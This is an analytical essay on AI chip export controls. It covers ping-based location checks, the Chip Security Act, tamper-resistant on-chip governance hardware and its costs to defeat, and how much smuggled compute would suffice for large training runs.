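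Satellite positioning is more precise than the ping method but less useful. GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have already demonstrated the ping method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using ordinary rented Google servers as landmarks.

Pings are also cheap. In 2024 the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is only 0.5% of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case.

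A ping can't show who is using the chip or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that pings also offer limited visibility during shipping and storage, when many chips disappear.

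### The CSET comparison

*Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the available methods for tracking chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the findings in an interview on CSET's site, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

The researchers reviewed five groups of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

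Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. For example, IAPS warns that an owner can stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario.

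This consistency suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one convenient assumption. But the 10 million scenarios are simulated, so if the model leaves out some way of defeating pings, running more of them won't reveal the mistake.

A ranking per dollar also doesn't show how much enforcement to buy. Suppose pings cost $1 million and find 100 diverted chips, while inspections cost $10 million and find 500. Pings find twice as many per dollar, but a government that wants to find the other 400 still has to pay for inspectors. CSET therefore recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up leads.

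Feldgoise expects location checks to help by producing leads and by making smugglers spend money on defeating them. He said the added cost could deter some smuggling, "but exactly how much is unknowable".

### From a missing chip to a punished dealer

A location check leads to punishment only if the chip is in the scheme, the check flags it after it is diverted, and officials act on the flag, so the chance of punishment is again a product of probabilities. Suppose the scheme covers 40% of smuggled chips, the check flags 80% of those, and officials act on half of the flags. The chance that a smuggled chip leads to punishment is then 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 16%.

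| Change to the scheme | Covered | Flagged | Acted on | Chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% | 50% | 16% |
| Perfect flagging | 40% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Officials act on every flag | 40% | 80% | 100% | 32% |
| Full coverage | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Perfect flagging, and officials act on every flag | 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The result can never exceed the smallest of the three factors. With 40% coverage, officials can punish at most 40% of diversions, even if the technology works perfectly and they pursue every case. Coverage will probably be the smallest factor at first. Nvidia's location software monitors more than 100,000 chips, probably on the order of 1% of the world's AI compute.

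Smugglers will also prefer chips sold before the scheme began if those are easier to move, so the scheme will cover a smaller share of smuggled chips than of all chips. Pushing smugglers toward older chips would still have some value, because those chips are slower and limited in number.

Epoch AI roughly guesses that a quarter of smuggled compute is already detected. If location checks independently detected 32% (40% coverage times an 80% flagging rate), about 49% would be detected in total. If officials still punished the dealer in half of those cases, the chance of punishment would rise from about 12% to 24%.

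That assumes officials can handle almost twice as many cases. If they can only handle as many as before, they will act on about a quarter of the discoveries instead of half, and the average dealer's chance of punishment will stay at 12%. More leads might still help them pick the most important cases.

Even a 24% chance wouldn't stop the high-margin dealer in the earlier example, whom a $100 million fine deters only when the chance reaches 40%. If location checks raised that dealer's cost of evasion from $10 million to $20 million, a 30% chance would be enough, and if they raised it to $30 million, a 20% chance would be. A 24% chance would therefore deter the dealer if the checks added $20 million to its costs, but not if they added $10 million, and nobody has measured how much they would add. Feldgoise's caution about the size of the effect therefore seems right.

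### Chips that go silent

Smugglers are unlikely to let a stolen chip in Shenzhen answer location pings. They will keep it off the network used for the check, so officials will mostly see missing replies. If missing replies have no consequences, smugglers can defeat the check by disconnecting the chip.

Chips that haven't been smuggled can also fail to respond to a location check. Some are broken, in storage or disconnected from the network, and some owners keep sensitive systems off the internet altogether. Suppose a scheme covers a million chips abroad, smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, and the check correctly flags 80% of those, or 16,000. If 1% of the other chips don't respond, they add 9,800 false flags, and 62% of all flags are correct. If 5% don't respond, they add 49,000 false flags, and only about 25% of all flags are correct.

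Waiting helps separate the two, because a network fault usually ends while a smuggled chip stays silent. But it also gives a violator time to use the chips. In 30 days at full rated speed, 5,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A fixed grace period long enough to avoid most false alarms could therefore be long enough for a training run. Officials could instead shorten the wait as the number of silent chips grows, allowing a month for a single failed card but phoning the same day about a cluster of thousands.

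Chips that have never responded to a location check need a separate deadline. Otherwise a buyer could claim indefinitely that the servers are still in storage. The seller would have to report the delivery date, and the buyer would then have a set number of days to connect the chips or show them to an inspector.

IAPS suggests using pings first and sending inspectors, or asking for video, when something looks wrong. This also limits the harm from false alarms, since an honest owner would first face a question, not a penalty. Meanwhile, a seller can refuse new orders from an owner who can't account for the chips from earlier ones, which requires no prosecution, as the Megaspeed cutoff showed. Refusing orders works less well against a shell company that bought its chips in a single order.

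### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would have given chip exporters 180 days to comply. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. According to the text Rehman quotes, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to enable reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". Once the rule is in force, selling a covered chip abroad without a mechanism would be illegal. The rule would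 not cover chips already smuggled into China.

The act doesn't require pings, since a mechanism can be software, firmware (low-level software built into the device), hardware or a physical measure such as on-site audits. *MIT Technology Review* reported in November that company attestations were also an option, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). An attestation is the owner's own word, and the Danish taxpayers cheated far more on income they reported themselves than on income that others reported for them, so accepting attestations alone would lose most of the benefit.

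Rehman thinks Commerce would choose the method, but supporters disagree. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says companies would be free to choose. Commerce could settle this when it writes the rule. CSET recommends at first letting companies use any method that meets its four criteria, which for now would mean pings or physical inspections.

The act also does not require a "kill switch" to turn a chip off remotely, or a backdoor into the data on it. Transformer makes this point against Nvidia, which had published a statement explaining why it opposed both.

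The act is now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal reports that the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last needed. When the final text came out on 8 December, Shepardson and Freifeld wrote that the House could vote as early as that week. The bill still needed votes in both houses and the president's signature. The deadlines and definitions above come from the March version, and negotiators may have changed them.

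The same bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licence requirement would cover part of what location checks miss, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia while the chips stay where they are supposed to be.

### Scheduled or random inspections

Rehman wants the act's "periodic" audits to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

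Advance notice weakens inspections most when the violation is temporary. Suppose an inspector visits a data centre once a year on a known date. The owner could use the chips for a forbidden four-month run just after one visit and be compliant again before the next. If the inspector instead has a one-in-twelve chance of visiting each month, the average number of visits is the same, but the chance of a visit is 29% during a four-month run and 58% during a ten-month run.

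Scheduled visits work better against smuggling, since chips in Shenzhen are hard to bring back for an audit. But advance notice gives the owner time to find substitutes. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies passing audits by showing inspectors non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. Random visits make this harder because companies would have to keep the replicas ready all the time.

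Inspectors can also test the servers during a visit by asking the chips to sign a fresh message from the inspector's computer, as in the ping method. A replica has no genuine key and can't sign, so the test would expose most dummies even if the owner knew the date in advance. It wouldn't expose real chips borrowed from another site, which is a reason to visit several of an owner's sites at once.

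Commerce could require surprise visits at short notice in its rules, since the word "periodic" in the American law doesn't exclude them. But inspectors would also need permission from the country where the data centre is, and operators would need a way to confirm that an inspector is genuine. Pings avoid some of this difficulty because a server can send one at any hour without anybody travelling. The practical combination is probably frequent pings, a few random visits and a targeted visit wherever a large group of chips stops responding.

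### What the industry says

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it and other industry groups had asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

Nvidia was apparently more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster wants the act to pass, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia later decided to make foreign cloud customers run its tracking software, which would be hard to explain if tracking were infeasible.

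The timetable is a more reasonable worry. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says the ping method may not need any because the keys are already in the chips. IAPS thinks companies could set it up in as little as six months, though Transformer says the time needed is unclear. The one-year limit in the March text seems achievable for software pings but much too short for new hardware.

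Nvidia worries that foreign customers will equate tracking with backdoors and buy elsewhere. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the act, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also rejects the comparison with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in government backdoor, because a location check doesn't let anybody read the customer's data.

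That answers the privacy objection better than the commercial one. A foreign ministry buying chips may not care whether the data goes first to Nvidia or to Washington, since an American company has to obey American law. Buyers who want the fastest chips have had few alternatives so far, but the commercial objection would become more serious as Chinese chips improve.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns that the scheme would build an "attack surface", meaning new points where hackers could try to break in. The risk depends on the design. A landmark that only times signed replies handles very little information, while software that reports on a whole data centre's equipment gives an intruder much more to steal. R Street also complains that passing the act through the defence bill inhibits debate. This criticism is fair, because the act lets Commerce choose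 between methods as different as timing signed replies and accepting a company's own statement of where its chips are.

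## Must a control built into a chip be unbreakable to be useful?

A breakable control still works against large violations if the violator has to break it again on every chip, but it is nearly useless if someone can break it once and copy the method to other chips for almost nothing. No government has yet tested such a control against a determined rival, so the evidence comes from designs, related security hardware and one consumer product.

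### Counting, licensing and refusing

The simplest on-chip control, a FLOP meter, would let a regulator compare the FLOP a developer declares with the FLOP the hardware recorded. Ansari suggests adapting chips' existing counters for domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and saving tougher hardware for international agreements.

Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a chip whose renewable licence runs out drops to 1% of its normal speed. Intel's On Demand service already locks and unlocks processor features in a similar way. At full rated speed, 50,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days, but at 1% of that speed they would need more than six years.

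The most ambitious controls would block particular workloads, such as training a model beyond a set number of FLOP or without a required safety test. This is hard because a single chip only does ordinary matrix multiplication, so the control has to detect what thousands of chips are doing together.

Hardware that restricts its own users is common. CNAS (2024) points out that iPhones block unauthorised apps and that Google remotely checks whether anyone has compromised the chips in its data centres. The iPhone is the closer comparison to a control on AI chips, because its lock restricts the person holding the device.

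Designers disagree about where on a chip to put the control. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which would disable a piece of essential circuitry if it found no valid licence. With 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Someone tampering with the chip would have to get past most of the blocks instead of a single weak point. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for each block's own defences. The blocks also share one design, so any logical flaw would be present in all 10,000.

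### How flexHEG works

The main alternative is a single well-protected box. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call their version flexHEG. It would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip, its memory and a small second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a secure enclosure.
2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out.
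3. It checks this activity against a set of rules. If the owner only needs to prove something, it signs a certificate, for example that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. The certificate reveals nothing else about the model.
4. If the rules also call for enforcement, it stops the chip from doing forbidden work.
5. At regular intervals, perhaps every three months, the owner has to install an approved update, or the guarantee processor blocks the chip.
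6. If somebody opens the enclosure, separate sensors trigger the deletion of its secret keys, so the device can no longer sign certificates. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Chips that pass results back and forth can count the same FLOP twice. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a single total, the first would add its 2,000 to the incoming 3,000 and get 5,000. Their design instead keeps a separate count for each contributing chip and sends the full list with the data. The first chip's 2,000 operations are then already on the list, so the total stays at 3,000.

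A developer could also try to hide earlier work by feeding a half-trained model into a "new" run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or make the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait between runs, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months. A developer could still complete the larger run, but others would have more than two years to notice.

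The enclosure is hard to build. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape without leaving an opening for tools. Chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. Technicians can't easily repair a chip in an enclosure that must stay closed. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in larger enclosures, but an attacker who opens a larger enclosure gets more chips at once.

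False alarms could be expensive too. If the destructive version wrongly fired on one chip in 1,000 each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. A large company could tolerate that loss, but not a design fault that set off many enclosures at once.

Similar enclosures already protect the small processors that banks and governments use for encryption. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for such hardware, and no public report that anyone had broken them. Researchers have broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. The design's usefulness depends largely on how much this would cost per device, which they think is hard to estimate.

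### What it costs to defeat a control

Finding an attack that works costs A once, and applying it costs c per chip. Defeating the control on n chips costs A + cn, or A/n + c per chip.

Suppose a violator has 50,000 chips. If the attack takes $1,000 of physical work on each chip and almost no preparation, the total is $50 million. If the violator instead spends $5 million finding a software break that works on every chip, the cost is $100 a chip. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the real costs.

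| Chips | Physical attack, total | Physical attack, per chip | Software break, total | Software break, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $0.5 million | $1,000 | $5 million | $10,000 |
| 5,000 | $5 million | $1,000 | $5 million | $1,000 |
| 50,000 | $50 million | $1,000 | $5 million | $100 |
| 500,000 | $500 million | $1,000 | $5 million | $10 |

The physical attack is cheaper below 5,000 chips, and the software break is cheaper above that. This is a problem for a policy aimed at large training runs, because the violators it most needs to stop gain the most from a software break. Whoever finds the break can also sell it. Ten buyers splitting the $5 million cost would pay $500,000 each, which puts the break within reach of groups that could not have found it themselves.

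Even the physical attack is fairly cheap in this example, at $1,000, or 3–4% of the manufacturer's price of an H100. That wouldn't deter buyers who already pay the far larger premium on smuggled chips.

Unlocking chips costs much more if tampering often ruins them. Suppose the attack destroys one chip in five, and each chip costs $30,000. Unlocking then costs the violator about $8,750 per working chip, counting the value of the chips destroyed. To end up with 50,000 unlocked chips, the violator must start with 62,500 and spend nearly $440 million on the attack. If the attack destroys half the chips, that cost rises to $1.6 billion. A self-destruct feature can therefore make a large attack very expensive even if it sometimes fails.

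Physically unlocking chips also takes time. If each chip occupies a specialist workstation for four hours, 20 workstations running day and night would take about 14 months to unlock 50,000. The violator can buy more workstations, but each one needs trained staff, and a larger operation is harder to keep secret.

These costs count as hiding costs in the deterrence formula. In the earlier example, a violator gains $100 million from a run and, if caught, pays a $200 million penalty but keeps the gain. If the attack is the only hiding cost, the authorities need a 48% chance of catching the violator to deter a run that uses the $5 million software break. With the $50 million physical attack, they need only 25%. At $440 million, the run isn't worth doing even with no chance of being caught.

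A control's value therefore depends mainly on whether an attack scales, meaning whether success on one chip makes the next one cheap.

| Class of attack | Does one success unlock other chips? |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the control's software or rules | Yes, every chip with the same flaw |
| Theft of the key that signs licences | Yes, every chip that accepts the key |
| Backdoor planted in design or manufacture | Yes, potentially a whole production run |
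| Theft of one chip's own key | No |
| Physical tampering with one chip | No, though practice may make the next one cheaper |

Regular updates limit the damage from a software flaw. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each new licence should require a minimum software version, so that a chip without the latest fix stops working when its old licence expires. This does not help if an attacker has already removed the licence check from the chip. Three months is also a long time to leave a flaw open, since 50,000 H100s could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that period.

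### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried something similar on a mass-market product. In 2021, people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers couldn't get them. To keep some cards available for gaming, Nvidia limited their mining speed and enforced the limit with standard hardware security features, according to the funding announcement *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*.

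The first limited card, the RTX 3060, went on sale in February 2021 and mined Ethereum at about half speed. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lifted the limit in some set-ups. Later that year, mining programs recovered part of the lost speed on other limited cards. In May 2022, a mining company released software that recovered all of it. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining.

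The limit held in full for a few months and in part for a little over a year. For a while it made the cards less profitable to miners, as intended, and it lasted for much of the period that mattered. But cards stayed scarce and expensive throughout 2021, and nobody can say how much worse the shortage would have been without the limit.

Every important failure of Nvidia's mining limit was in software, and each spread easily to other cards without miners having to open them. An AI chip with a dedicated guarantee processor should resist attack better than a consumer card, though its attackers could be much better funded. Nvidia's customers also faced no penalty for removing the limit, whereas a company that did the same to a regulated AI chip would risk its business.

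### What firms and non-state groups can do

With a commercial firm, the main danger is that its engineers quietly exploit a software flaw and explain it away later. Physical tampering is riskier for the firm because it leaves evidence on the premises and involves more staff, any of whom might talk. Petrie and Aarne compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part in technical changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. That case offers limited reassurance, because the deception lasted for years and outside testers, not whistleblowers, exposed it. For firms, good software security and occasional independent tests would matter more than an enclosure that can withstand laboratory attacks.

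Non-state groups might open a few chips, which may be enough to steal a model stored on one of them. To unlock thousands, they would probably have to buy a software exploit.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for the full design because, without tamper-proof hardware, there are many cheap ways to undermine monitoring. That is a good reason to strengthen the hardware, but weaker hardware may still be useful, because an attack that is cheap on one chip can be expensive to carry out on 50,000.

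### When a broken seal is enough

A state can probably open any single chip, so Ansari's standard for states is tamper-evident design. This standard is modeled on nuclear inspection, where inspectors look for signs of cheating rather than try to make it physically impossible.

Inspectors can detect widespread tampering by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a state has secretly opened 5,000 of its 50,000 declared chips. An inspector who examines 30 chips at random has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the opened ones. Even if the seals show signs of tampering on only half of the opened chips, the inspector has a 79% chance of detecting at least one with 30 checks and a 95% chance with 60.

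Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be beaten, but think it would be difficult to do this undetected on a large share of a data centre's chips. That is plausible if beating each seal takes separate work. It is wrong if the state finds a way to reseal every enclosure perfectly, because inspectors would then find nothing however many chips they checked.

Small violations are harder to find. If the state opened only 500 of the 50,000 chips, 30 checks would find one just 26% of the time, and the inspector would need about 300 checks to reach 95%. Inspectors also have to account for chips that the owner reports as lost or broken, since those are the obvious ones to tamper with.

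Tamper evidence is not enough in several situations:

- **The inspectors can't come back.** A state that openly leaves an agreement doesn't care what the seals show. Petrie and Aarne say that only an enclosure that disables the chip helps here.
- **The inspectors come back too late.** A cluster of 50,000 H100s can pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under a month, so a yearly visit may find the evidence long after the run has ended.
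- **The chip has left the system.** Nobody will inspect a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, so a broken seal there tells no one anything. Only a licence that expires would still have an effect.
- **The attack leaves no mark.** A software break doesn't disturb the seal, and neither does a backdoor that somebody added at the factory.
- **One chip is enough.** A thief who wants a copy of a model may need to open only a single device.

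The smuggling case matters most at present, because export controls are the main hardware control that governments enforce. Against smuggling, a modest lock that needs renewing is more useful than an excellent seal. For agreements between states, the seal is probably more useful, as long as inspectors keep their access.

### Who controls the licences?

Lennart Heim, who defended compute thresholds as a first filter, has been more cautious about intrusive controls. According to Ansari, Heim and two colleagues warned that such controls could infringe on civil liberties, and that centralising control of compute could entrench inequalities of power. In other work, Heim and colleagues judged that detailed checks on a workload still required looking at the customer's code or data, though they thought the technology was getting closer to removing that need.

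The flexHEG design addresses the privacy objection by having the guarantee processor do its checks inside the enclosure and release only the result. The processor's design is open source, so anyone can inspect it. This works in principle, but automatic checking still needs a lot of research. Petrie and Aarne's first alternative is to give auditors detailed logs, which is what Heim warns about.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that updates could require signatures from several governments, so that no single one could impose new restrictions. They also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can set it off remotely. But sharing control among a few powerful states still leaves every other country dependent on them. It also means that a dispute between those governments could block renewals and shut down data centres that comply with the rules.

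Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback that nobody could revoke, which would let chips keep running at reduced speed. If it had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owner's cooperation. Making a control easier for governments to repair therefore also makes it easier for them to abuse, and no design avoids this trade-off completely.

Nvidia's objection to "kill switches" applies directly to licences that can stop a chip, though Transformer rejected it in the case of location checks. The designers hope that security will help sell the hardware, because the same enclosure would protect a developer's models from theft. That might persuade AI companies, but it would do little to reassure a government that worries about its chips being switched off.

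### The chips that already exist

A control built into new chips does nothing about chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG hardware to the leading chip designs would take one to four years. After that, the older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. They would therefore remain useful for that work for 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start on the new designs, or longer if chip production slows.

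The estimate relies on rapid growth. Nvidia's installed computing power has been growing about 2.3-fold a year. If that continues, the chips that existed when the new ones launched will make up at most 43% of the total after one year, 19% after two and 8% after three.

But older chips can become a smaller share of the world's compute without becoming fewer. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 50,000 would be about 0.2%. Chips of that age may be too few and too slow to compete at the frontier but still be plenty for a violator who only wants to reach a fixed level of capability. The chips already smuggled into China will also never carry the new controls.

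Retrofitting could shorten the wait. Petrie and Aarne think the best place to start is the network card, which operators can replace and which connects each group of chips to the rest of the data centre. They estimate that a dedicated $10 million to $100 million project could lead to deployment in two to four years if the parts fit together easily. They originally aimed for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely. Retrofitting also needs the owner's permission, so it suits a company that wants to prove its compliance but not one that is hiding its chips.

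### Recognising a chip by its hardware

Chips that lack special enclosures can also be made more useful without retrofitting. Someone can defeat a location check by extracting a chip's secret key and using it elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by a hardware fingerprint instead. In small-scale tests, the first version recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy.

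Small differences between chips of the same model make it possible to fingerprint each one. A thief who copied a chip's key would then also need to imitate that chip's physical behaviour, which could be much harder.

The result is promising, but small tests can't show how the method would perform on a million chips. A perfect score on 100 chips is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. At that rate, a check on 100,000 honest chips could raise 3,000 false alarms. The method also has to keep working when chips age, when they run at different temperatures, and when someone tries to fool it.

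## How much compute can leak before it is enough for a dangerous training run?

About 1,800 H100-equivalents working together for three months can complete a training run at the EU's threshold, and about 92,000 could match the largest run on public record. Smugglers had probably brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. How much that matters depends on the harm a government wants to prevent and on how many of those chips one organisation can gather.

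### Harms that need many chips and harms that need one run

Some harms grow with every leaked chip. An army that uses AI to analyse drone footage can process about twice as much with twice as many chips. If the worry is a rival's total AI capacity, stopping half the smuggling removes about half of the capacity that smuggling would add, so even a weak control helps.

Other harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, could come from a single completed training run. Suppose that run needs 20,000 chips for three months. Cutting a buyer's supply from 200,000 chips to 100,000 would not prevent the run, because the buyer would still have five times as many as it needs. Cutting it from 20,000 to 10,000 would make the run take six months.

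The requirement therefore only makes sense with a time limit. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months, though a typical run takes about 100 days. It counts a control as "effectively safe" if the control stretches the run to three years or more, since the state of the art will have moved on by then. That standard suits a company racing its competitors better than a patient group that wants one particular capability.

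### What the leaked chips could compute

Epoch AI's H100-equivalents measure operations on 8-bit numbers, and an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these a second. Chips in a large run are often idle, so a realistic estimate assumes about 35% of that speed. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 5 × 10²⁶ in 90 days.

The same calculation for 660,000 H100-equivalents gives about 3.6 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's range for the leak, 290,000 to 1.6 million, gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ to 8.7 × 10²⁷.

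These figures fit with an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. At 35% utilisation, 200,000 H100-equivalents would reach about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

The table shows how many H100-equivalents would be enough for training runs of different sizes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the developer's reported compute for DeepSeek-V3 and Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Grok 4 figure is also an Epoch AI estimate.

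| Run or threshold | FLOP | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips needed for 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 600 | 100 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 1,800 | 300 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 630 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ | 18,000 | 3,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 92,000 | 15,000 |

The California threshold comes from SB 53, a state law that requires transparency and incident reports from developers above it. The smuggled chips, working together for 90 days, could do 36 times as much computing as the threshold and about seven times as much as it took to train Grok 4.

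Grok 4 is the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, but there may be larger ones in 2026, since developers often publish too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use roughly 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than all the smuggled chips could perform in 90 days. This is only a rough guide because the trend is uneven: GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

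### Scattered chips and unequal operations

No single organisation has all the smuggled chips. Epoch AI cites reports of more than 70 distributors in 2024, many of which sold only dozens of chips a month. One seller told *The New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer with 300 H100s would need about a year and a half to reach even the EU threshold.

The trade also has a few very large channels. Epoch AI puts the alleged Supermicro diversion at about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the missing Megaspeed chips at about 111,000. Neither figure shows how many chips ended up with one customer. If one laboratory received a fifth of the Supermicro total, it could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

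A country can also build up compute with legal chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents of the company's own Ascend chips. At 35% utilisation, the site could perform about 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, close to the total used to train Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the site at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So China is far behind in total capacity but doesn't need smuggled chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

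An owner rarely devotes every chip to one run. Transformer cites an estimate that OpenAI used 44% of its compute to run models for customers. Developers also use more compute on experiments before the final run. A laboratory that follows a published recipe can skip many of those experiments, so the need for them hinders violators at the frontier most.

Operations at different levels of precision aren't equivalent either. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but with larger rounding errors. A developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic would get about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 90 days, half the earlier figure. Those operations can be as useful as a larger number of less precise ones, so the totals are only accurate to within a factor of two or so.

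ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same 8-bit measure but warns against relying on operation counts alone, because memory and the links between chips also matter, especially for running models after training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Measuring a leak in H100-equivalents can therefore understate the harms that grow with the amount of compute leaked.

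### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. The number of chips needed for a 90-day run would fall from 18,000 to 6,000 and then to 2,000.

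A leak that is too small today can therefore become large enough without any more smuggling. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models this process. Once a developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls, and more groups find it worth acquiring. Controls can then weaken even if the policy stays the same, because regulators have to watch more groups on a limited budget. Sytsma concludes that export controls and cloud rules can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities but may not contain it permanently.

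If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a control that halves a violator's chips delays that capability by about 7.6 months, the time algorithms take to make up a factor of two. The delay is shorter if the violator is also adding chips. In the last column, the violator's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

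| Reduction in the violator's chips | Delay if only algorithms improve | Delay if the violator's compute also grows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 14 months |
| 99% | 50 months | 27 months |

Each further tenfold cut in leakage adds the same delay, so even very strict enforcement eventually fails. Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences and to control whatever else a violator needs to turn an AI capability into harm. For a biological weapon, that might include laboratory materials. This is good advice if those inputs are scarce, but a violator using a model to find software flaws needs little besides a computer.

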